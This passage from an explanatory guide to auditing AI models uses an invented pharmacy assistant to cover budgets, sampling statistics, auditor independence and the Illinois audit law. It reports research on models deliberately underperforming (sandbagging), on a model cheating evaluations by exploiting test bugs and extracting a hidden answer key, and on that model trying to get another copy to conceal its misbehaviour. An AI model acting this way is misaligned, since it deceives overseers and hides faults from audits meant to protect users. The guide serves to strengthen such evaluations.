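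A small effect matters more for some claims than for others. A shift of one percentage point hardly affects a comparison between systems that fail 20% and 40% of the time. But the same shift could mean that the pharmacy chain's system fails 0.8% of the time in testing, which supports the claim of fewer than 1 in 100, and 1.8% of the time in use, which refutes it. The studies so far don't provide a standard correction, because even the direction of the effect varies between models, so the auditor has to check the system being audited.

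### Finding deliberate underperformance

An auditor testing whether the assistant can explain how to forge a prescription has a different worry, that the assistant can do it but hides the ability. SecureBio lists this behaviour, called sandbagging, among the problems that evaluators of biological risk haven't conclusively solved.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by the UK AI Security Institute with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how well auditors can detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. One team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers verify the models' real ability. The other three did not sandbag, but the team could give any of the five odd behaviours to confuse the auditors. A second team, acting as auditors, had to identify which models were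 underperforming and on which tests.

| | Methods allowed | Time allowed | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | Reading transcripts, varying prompts, probes | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| Second phase | Also training the models | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the investigators classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly accused all three honest ones. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. Odd habits made honest models look suspicious in transcripts and also misled the probes. The investigators were then allowed to train the models, which helped them find the one they had missed. At an assumed $150 an hour, the 240 hours would have cost $36,000.

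The result is discouraging, but it comes from one team and a handful of models, which is too few to establish a detection rate. The task may have been harder than a real case, because the organisers trained the models directly to underperform, so the models did not have to reason about it. A system that planned its underperformance might leave traces in its reasoning, but it might also resist the investigators in ways these models did not.

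### Scores that depend on how auditors treat cheating

Exploiting the scorer in a capability test makes a system look more able than it is. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallows. It detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

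METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. They differ only in what happens to the attempts where the model cheated:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, with the same model, tasks and attempts. An invented example shows why the rule for counting cheating matters. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at long tasks. It solves 8 honestly, fails 4 and cheats on 8. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the auditor discards those attempts and 80% if cheating counts as success.

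None of the rules for scoring a cheating attempt shows whether the model could have done the work honestly. Counting cheating as failure assumes that it couldn't. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success may suit a claim about what an unscrupulous user could get done, but only if the same shortcuts exist outside the test, which is usually not true of a hidden answer key.

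METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art. METR also notes that the wording of the tasks and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. An auditor with the same problem can publish all three results, close the loophole and run the affected tasks again.

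METR found the openness of the cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It adds that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, since it could have learned to avoid detection. A conventional test before release can't tell such a model from a well-behaved one, and METR says that doing so would take deep access to OpenAI's internal systems. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.)

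### What an auditor can do about it

The main responses differ in what they cost and in which of these problems they address.

| Response | Main cost | Evidence it can provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic scenarios | Design time | Behaviour when fewer cues reveal the test | Realism may change the task too |
| Tests built from real use | Access to private conversations | Behaviour on requests that people actually made | Rare attacks may be missing |
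| Fine-tuning | Training access and correct examples | Ability that prompting doesn't draw out | Honest systems may improve too |
| Inspecting internal activity | Access to internals and specialists | Signs of unspoken recognition | Present methods are unreliable |
| Monitoring after release | Expert reading of real answers | The failure rate in use | Harm may come first |

*Realistic scenarios* can start with changes that cost almost nothing. Donnelly and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning described items as test questions in 35% to 45% of cases on three exam-style benchmarks. For the harmful requests in HarmBench, the figure was 0.5%, although in 14% of cases the reasoning expressed suspicion that the request was meant to evaluate the model. The pharmacy auditor can therefore drop the answer options from the medical quiz, write the questions as customers would, and mix in requests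 about orders and opening hours.

Making the task plausible may do more to keep a model from recognising a test than adding detail to the setting. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* studied open models acting as agents and found that their awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. For example, a customer might plausibly ask about a lost prescription even in a bare chat window, but would be unlikely to explain at length why forgery would be justified.

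Realism can also change the measured rate of misbehaviour for reasons unrelated to evaluation awareness. This may explain why reward-hacking scores fell when Slater and colleagues used a real codebase. Their judges gave most conversations the lowest possible score for evaluation awareness, so there is little sign that a change in awareness caused the fall. An auditor can check for this by varying a scenario's realism while keeping the same opportunity to misbehave at the same point in the conversation.

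*Tests built from real use* require much less guessing about what looks natural. The auditor takes a real conversation, removes the last reply and has the system write a new one. At the assumed $0.10 per answer, 1,000 replies cost $100, but the pharmacy chain also has to protect its customers' medical details.

Even these tests may contain clues. When Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's conversations, every judge found those written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. After the researchers replaced as many as nine of the final messages, the original model still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models as the system under test. A pharmacy chain updating its assistant may already have such conversations, but a company launching its first product won't. Li and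 colleagues measured only how the conversations looked to other models, so it isn't known how much these clues affect behaviour.

*Fine-tuning*, or further training on a small set of examples, is the most promising answer to sandbagging. In the second phase of the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, training on a single correct demonstration from the test restored full performance in every underperforming model. Some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so the method was poor at identifying those that were. But to check a claim that a system can't do something dangerous, an auditor needs to know what it can do after training, not whether it was sandbagging before.

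The demonstration has to come from the task in question, because training on other tasks, or training the model not to refuse, did not work. The auditor therefore needs at least one correct answer to the dangerous task and permission to train the model on it. An auditor who can only use a public chatbot cannot do this. Models trained to underperform unless given a password may also be easier to restore to full performance than models that underperform in pursuit of their own goals.

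*Inspecting internal activity* might reveal that a system has recognised a test even if it never says so. To find out whether current methods can do this, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, but not to mention this in its reasoning. They then checked each method's results against the presence or absence of the sign. They tried ten probes, 22 readings from a method that translates internal activity into words, and a separate model trained to answer questions about that activity. None consistently beat chance.

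The researchers regard this as an easy case because their model relied on conspicuous cues. However, the label was imperfect. When a prompt stated outright that the conversation was an evaluation, the sign appeared in 94% of answers on HarmBench but in under 1% on a set of agent scenarios, so some of the apparent failures may be faults in the label.

Changing internal activity has worked better than reading it, at least when researchers knew what they were looking for. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to act differently in tests. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. An auditor with access to the pharmacy assistant's internals could run the same questions with and without such an adjustment. A large difference would be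 a warning. If there is no difference, either the assistant behaves consistently or the adjustment missed its target. The auditor can tell which only by using a positive control like Hua's model.

*Monitoring after release* measures the failure rate in use directly. Suppose the assistant's test showed a failure rate of 1%, and physicians then read 200 randomly chosen answers from real conversations, at a cost of $40,000. They have a 94% chance of finding six or more dangerous answers if the rate in use is 5%, but less than a 2% chance if it is 1%. This comparison would detect the problem with the assistant described at the start of this section without measuring what it recognises.

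By then, the assistant has already given those answers to customers. A company can reduce the harm by releasing the system in stages, starting with its own staff. METR credits OpenAI's monitoring of internal use with revealing incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. But staff may not use a system as customers do, and monitoring can't support a claim about rare attacks until someone has attempted one.

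## Planning a whole audit on a fixed budget

The pharmacy chain now wants an assistant that can act as well as answer. The new version reads customers' records, checks stock, writes to doctors and sends medicine orders to a branch. The chain plans to release it in four weeks and has given an auditor $200,000 to test three claims:

- Fewer than 1 in 100 answers about medicines are dangerous.
- Fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks end with the assistant sending an order that could kill the customer.
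- The assistant behaves the same way when nobody is observing it.

The example and its prices are invented. One run of the assistant costs $0.50, and an AI judge adds $0.10. Experts charge $150 an hour, so it costs $20 for a pharmacist to spend eight minutes reading an answer. A realistic scenario costs $50 to write and check, and a verdict from the panel of physicians costs $200.

### Dangerous answers: below 1 in 100

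The auditor can afford to test this claim properly. The chain has a log of real conversations with the old assistant. The auditor picks 1,250 at random, removes the last reply from each and has the new version write a replacement. A pharmacist reads every new reply, and the panel judges only those the pharmacist marks as dangerous or doubtful. If the pharmacist marks about 40, the whole sample costs $33,600.

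Pharmacists will miss some dangerous answers. To find out how many, the auditor spends another $1,200 to mix in 60 answers from the old log that physicians have already confirmed as dangerous. If the pharmacists miss several of the 60, the auditor has to tighten the pass mark.

The sample can't cover requests that customers never made to the old assistant. That assistant couldn't order anything, so nobody asked it to "reorder all my tablets". A pass therefore supports the claim only for the kinds of question in the log.

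### Lethal orders: below 1 in 10,000

Supporting this claim takes about 30,000 independent runs without a failure. The auditor can afford to run the assistant 30,000 times with an AI judge, which costs $18,000, but writing 30,000 realistic scenarios costs $1.5 million. The auditor could instead write fewer scenarios and vary the names, medicines and wording in each, but the assistant would tend to succeed or fail on all variations of a scenario together. The table assumes a correlation of 0.1 between results on variations of the same scenario.

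| Scenarios | Variations of each | Runs | Cost | Upper bound after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 20 | 12,000 | $37,200 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 600 | 50 | 30,000 | $48,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 4,000 | 27 | 108,000 | $264,800 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 | 30,000 | $1,518,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The 4,000-scenario design is about the cheapest that reaches the target, but it costs more than the whole budget. Even if the auditor could afford it, the bound would apply to real use only if the scenarios resembled real use and the assistant didn't recognise them as tests. With 600 scenarios, going from 20 variations of each to 50 would cost another $10,800 and barely improve the bound. The auditor therefore pays for 20 variations of each, or 12,000 runs, and looks for another kind of evidence.

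One option that follows from Kaur's analysis is to count a more common event. Suppose a lethal order can leave the pharmacy only if the assistant drafts it and then overrides a warning from the ordering software. If the assistant drafts one in fewer than 1 in 100 tasks and overrides fewer than 1 in 100 of the warnings that follow, fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks end with a lethal order leaving the pharmacy.

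The auditor needs 368 independent clean trials to show each of those two limits with 97.5% confidence, which gives 95% confidence in both together. The broad screen of 12,000 runs can test the drafts. To test the warnings, the auditor spends $18,600 planting 368 lethal drafts in the assistant's unfinished work and checking whether the assistant overrides the software.

The multiplication assumes that the assistant heeds warnings about its own mistakes as reliably as warnings about planted ones, which the auditor can't test well. It may not, since the misunderstanding that led it to write a lethal draft could also lead it to dismiss the warning. The multiplication also assumes that every lethal order triggers a warning, but some may not, for example when an allergy is missing from the customer's record. The budget therefore supports the figure of 1 in 10,000 only under these two assumptions,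 and the auditor has to state them next to it.

### Behaviour when nobody is observing

The auditor runs 2,000 tasks twice, once with the assistant told in its instructions that staff review every order and once with it told that nobody does. The auditor then compares how often the assistant skips a required check with a pharmacist. If the result differs in 8% of the pairs, the standard error of the difference in skip rates is 0.6 percentage points, and the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 1.8 points. The runs cost $2,400.

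To test whether the comparison can detect such a shift, an engineer spends 40 hours ($6,000) training a version that skips more checks when nobody reviews its orders. The auditor then runs the same comparison on that version.

The auditor cannot establish the original claim before release on any budget, because the assistant may treat both versions of the task as tests. The auditor can support a narrower claim, such as "Telling the assistant that nobody reviewed its orders changed how often it skipped the pharmacist check by no more than two percentage points."

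### The order of work

| Stage | Working days | What the money buys | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 1–3 | 200 tasks scored by two pharmacists and three AI judges, with 20 panel verdicts | $12,200 |
| Decision study | 4–5 | 20 hours of a statistician's time | $3,000 |
| Broad screen | 5–9 | 12,000 scenario runs, 368 planted orders, 2,000 paired tasks | $64,200 |
| Automated auditors | 8–11 | 2,000 conversations, with an expert reading the 100 most suspicious | $17,500 |
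| Expert campaigns | 10–15 | Three separate campaigns of 60 hours each | $27,000 |
| Confirmation | 15–19 | The 1,250 answers read by pharmacists, and ten findings reproduced | $37,800 |
| Management and report | 1–20 | 100 hours | $15,000 |
| Reserve | | | $23,300 |

The pilot shows where the noise comes from, and the statistician uses it to check the planned numbers of scenarios, variations and judges before the auditor pays for them. The cheap stages come before the expert campaigns so that experts don't spend time on failures a program could have found. For the campaigns, the auditor hires a pharmacist, a nurse who looks after people on many medicines, and a software security specialist, and keeps them from discussing their findings with each other.

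The pharmacists read their random sample near the end because the developer will probably fix some faults along the way. A sample from the first week would come from a version that no customer will use.

### Findings that move money

The auditor should write down in advance which results would change the plan. If the two pharmacists in the pilot disagree on more than, say, 1 answer in 20, the scoring guide is too vague, and the auditor should pay to rewrite it before buying thousands of runs. If the automated auditors can't find a planted fault, the auditor should move what's left of the budget for automated auditing to the experts. The auditor can decide whether to spend $9,000 on a third campaign by comparing the failures found in the first two. If they are mostly different, there are probably more to find, but if they are mostly the same, the auditor can cancel the third campaign.

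A single lethal order in the broad screen wouldn't refute the claim. The 12,000 runs provide about as much information as 4,100 independent ones, so an assistant that fails 1 time in 10,000 would produce at least one failure in about a third of such screens. But after the first failure, the auditor should stop buying new scenarios and have an expert find the cause.

Once the cause of a failure is known, a few hundred runs and a log search can refute a claim that the whole budget couldn't confirm. Suppose the nurse discovers that the assistant confuses family members who share an account, and that in repeated runs it sends a lethal order in 5% of such tasks. In the old log, 1 conversation in 100 comes from a shared account. The failure rate from this cause alone is then 5% × 1% = 5 in 10,000, which is five times the limit.

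Any fix means that the auditor has to repeat the affected tests, and this is the most likely use of the reserve.

### Stopping early without misleading anyone

The pharmacists need about a week to read the random sample, and the auditor will want to check the results every evening. Stopping as soon as the results look good would save money but make ordinary confidence intervals wrong.

Suppose the assistant's true rate of dangerous answers is exactly 1 in 100, so it shouldn't pass. It has a 5% chance of giving 299 answers without a failure. An auditor who sees a failure could extend the test to 473 answers and allow one failure, then to 628 and allow two, and so on up to 1,049 answers and five failures. Each of these tests would wrongly pass the assistant 5% of the time if the auditor chose it in advance, but an auditor who tries them in turn passes it about 13% of the time. Zhou, Vossler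 and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an auditor who continuously checks an ordinary test is certain to get a false result eventually.

Their remedy is to treat the test as a series of bets with imaginary money. The auditor starts with $1 and bets that the assistant's failure rate is 0.3%, against the assumption that it is 1% or more. After each answer, the auditor multiplies the money by the probability of that answer at 0.3%, divided by its probability at 1%:

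- a safe answer multiplies it by 0.997/0.99, or about 1.007
- a dangerous answer multiplies it by 0.003/0.01, or 0.3

If the true rate is 1% or more, these bets make no profit on average, no matter when the auditor stops. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every answer and pass the assistant as soon as the money reaches $20. Reaching $20 takes 426 safe answers if there are no failures, plus about 171 more for each failure.

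This freedom requires more answers than a test fixed in advance, which needs only 299 if all are clean. If the assistant's true failure rate is 0.3%, it has an 81% chance of passing within 1,250 answers, and the auditor reads about 770 on average. A fixed sample of 773 answers, with three failures allowed, would do about as well. The auditor saves money when the assistant is better than assumed. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, the auditor reads about 510 answers on average, which saves $5,200 compared with the fixed sample of 773.

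Those figures assume random sampling. Zhou and colleagues designed their method for a harder situation, in which the auditor uses each result to decide where to look next. Because the auditor is seeking out hard cases, the sample can't measure the average failure rate, but it can test the claim that the system reaches a target in *every* group above a certain size. Suppose the target is that 90% of answers are right in every group that makes up at least 5% of use. The auditor suspects that the system does worse on questions about children's doses, and bets that only 70% of those answers are right. Each wrong answer then triples the money, and each right one multiplies it by 7/9. Six wrong answers in the first 20 would bring it to about $22, enough for the auditor to stop and report that the claim is false.

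Passing such an audit takes longer and provides weaker evidence. The auditor sets a budget of cases for finding a weak group and can start betting that the search has failed only after using up that budget. A pass means that this search found no weak group, which is evidence about the whole system only if the search would have found a weak group if one existed. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, audits with a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a weak group.

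Zhou and colleagues report that some tests reached a conclusion with as few as 20 labelled answers, compared with maximum samples of 250 in one experiment and 400 in another. That is close to the best case, since an auditor who already knew the weak subject needed 15 to 25 labels in the first experiment, which used science questions with simulated scores. The second experiment tested a program that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The adaptive auditor, also a program, learned to concentrate on the categories with low accuracy and needed fewer labels than the fixed plans, but it had many weak categories to find, since 11 of the 28 were below the target. The method would suit the pharmacy auditor's search for weak subjects in the broad screen, but not the search for lethal orders, which are far too rare.

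### When a second auditor adds little

The chain might want to hire a second auditor and hope that two clean results are twice as reassuring as one. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects:

- who controls and pays the auditor
- how much of the same technology the auditor and the audited system use, such as the same family of language models
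- who could have altered the evidence without anyone noticing

The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. A regulator's own auditor would get 0 if it used the same model as the system under test and relied on that system's account of its own actions.

Shared technology matters because auditors who use it tend to miss the same faults. If each of two auditors misses a share *p* of faults, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

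$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

The AI investigator in AuditBench missed 42% of planted behaviours. The table shows what a second investigator with the same miss rate would add.

| Auditors | Correlation | Faults that at least one finds |
|---|---|---|
| One | – | 58% |
| Two | 0 | 82% |
| Two | 0.44 | 72% |
| Two | 0.9 | 60% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander derive 0.44 from a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges. Those judges scored text, so the figure is a rough guide for audits. It suggests that using models from different companies helps less than people might expect.

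People who share no technology can also miss the same things. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently from the same specification, failed together far more often than chance would predict. If the pharmacy's second auditor reuses the first one's 600 scenarios and scoring guide, the repeat can expose mistakes in running and counting the tests, but it can't show how the system handles a kind of patient that nobody thought to include. The chain would learn more by paying someone with a different background to write new scenarios.

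The grades are more useful as a checklist than as a score, because nobody has measured how well they predict what an audit will find. In one of Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, an internal team using an AI auditor from the same model family reports 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure depends on two assumed values, and other plausible values give anything from 2.0% to 15.7%. Their model also leaves out false alarms and the faults that human auditors find for themselves. The rule of taking the lowest grade ranks an audit with grades of 1, 3 and 3 below one with grades of 2, 2 and 2, even though in their model the two report about the same share of faults on average, and the first does better on the kind of fault each is worst at finding (51.6% reported, against 45.8%).

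### Short access, developers' control and the law

The plan assumes that the auditor has the final version for four weeks. Access before release is often shorter, so the auditor should prepare the scenarios, planted orders and faulty control versions before it begins, and run the pilot on an earlier version. Five pharmacists can then read the random sample in one week. Short access weakens the evidence on lethal orders most, because the 60-hour campaign is harder to compress. Splitting it between two experts gives each 30 hours, which may not be enough to find a fault that takes one person 40 hours.

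The chain may not control the language model either. If another company hosts it, that company can limit the number of queries, change the version during the audit or ask to approve the findings. The contract should fix the version, allow enough queries and let the auditor publish any restrictions placed on the audit. Evaluators who work inside the developer year-round would have more time and could watch a model develop. They would still depend on the developer for access, so their contract needs the same protections.

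Illinois will soon require some AI developers to commission audits. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The audit requirement covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that these companies must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The frontier AI laws in California and New York have no such requirement.

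An audit under the Act has a different purpose from the pharmacy's. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act. A developer could comply by publishing its safety framework, following it and reporting incidents, even if its model gave dangerous advice about medicines. The Act also wouldn't cover a pharmacy chain that builds its assistant on another company's model.

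The Act addresses several of the access problems. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, writes that the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted ones, though it may impose security and confidentiality protocols. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed, adds that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer apart from the fee, and that the fee can't depend on the result. The public sees only a redacted summary. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, although the developer must keep the report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

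CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports the main objection, from the technology industry group TechNet, that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms can already do the work. Both may be right, since capable firms can still reach different verdicts on the same developer if each decides for itself what substantial compliance means.

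### What the auditor has to report

To weigh the result, a reader needs to know:

- the exact claim tested, its unit, and the pass mark set before testing
- the version of the model, with its instructions, tools and safety filters
- where the test cases came from, and which kinds of use they leave out
- how many runs, failures and discarded runs each test produced
- the rule for stopping, and every change to the plan
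- who judged the answers, and how many known failures they caught and false alarms they raised
- how long the experts worked, with what access, and whether they found planted faults
- who paid, who could veto publication, and which models or data the auditor and the system share
- which records the conclusions rely on, who could have altered them, and whether they are complete
- the assumptions behind any figure that the tests didn't measure directly

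Genuine records can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a register of web pages in which 74 readings had stopped at exactly the software's size limit. Nobody had tampered with those records, but they may have covered only part of each page. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that auditors state, for every important record, whether the reading finished, what the record was drawn from and what they excluded. They also want the audit opinion signed by a named person with the authority to withhold it, even if AI systems did most of the testing.

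### When a result expires

An audit describes one version, so the auditor should state which changes end its validity. Illinois leaves much of this decision to developers. Under the Act, as Hunton describes it, a large developer's published framework must explain how the company decides that it has modified a model enough to need a new review. The pharmacy's auditor can be more specific:

| Change after the audit | What to repeat |
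|---|---|
| New wording in the assistant's instructions | The 1,250 conversations and the 2,000 paired tasks |
| A new tool or access to new records | The same tests, plus the planted orders and one expert campaign |
| A retrained or replaced language model | The whole audit |
| No known change for a year | A new random sample from recent conversations |

Repeating the 1,250 conversations with the new version costs about $6,500 if the advice changes in 15% of the replies, compared with $33,600 for the first sample. Generating the replies and having an AI judge mark those whose advice has changed costs $750. Pharmacists can read the marked replies for about $3,800. They should also read 100 of the unmarked replies, for $2,000, in case the AI judge missed a change. After a few repeats, the developer will have seen the conversations too often, and the auditor should draw new ones.

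The result may also no longer hold if the company that hosts the language model updates it without telling the chain. The chain should pay for a fixed version if the company offers one. Otherwise, it can run the same 100 tasks every night for $60 and call the auditor back when the answers change sharply. A test this small would miss a change in anything as rare as a lethal order.
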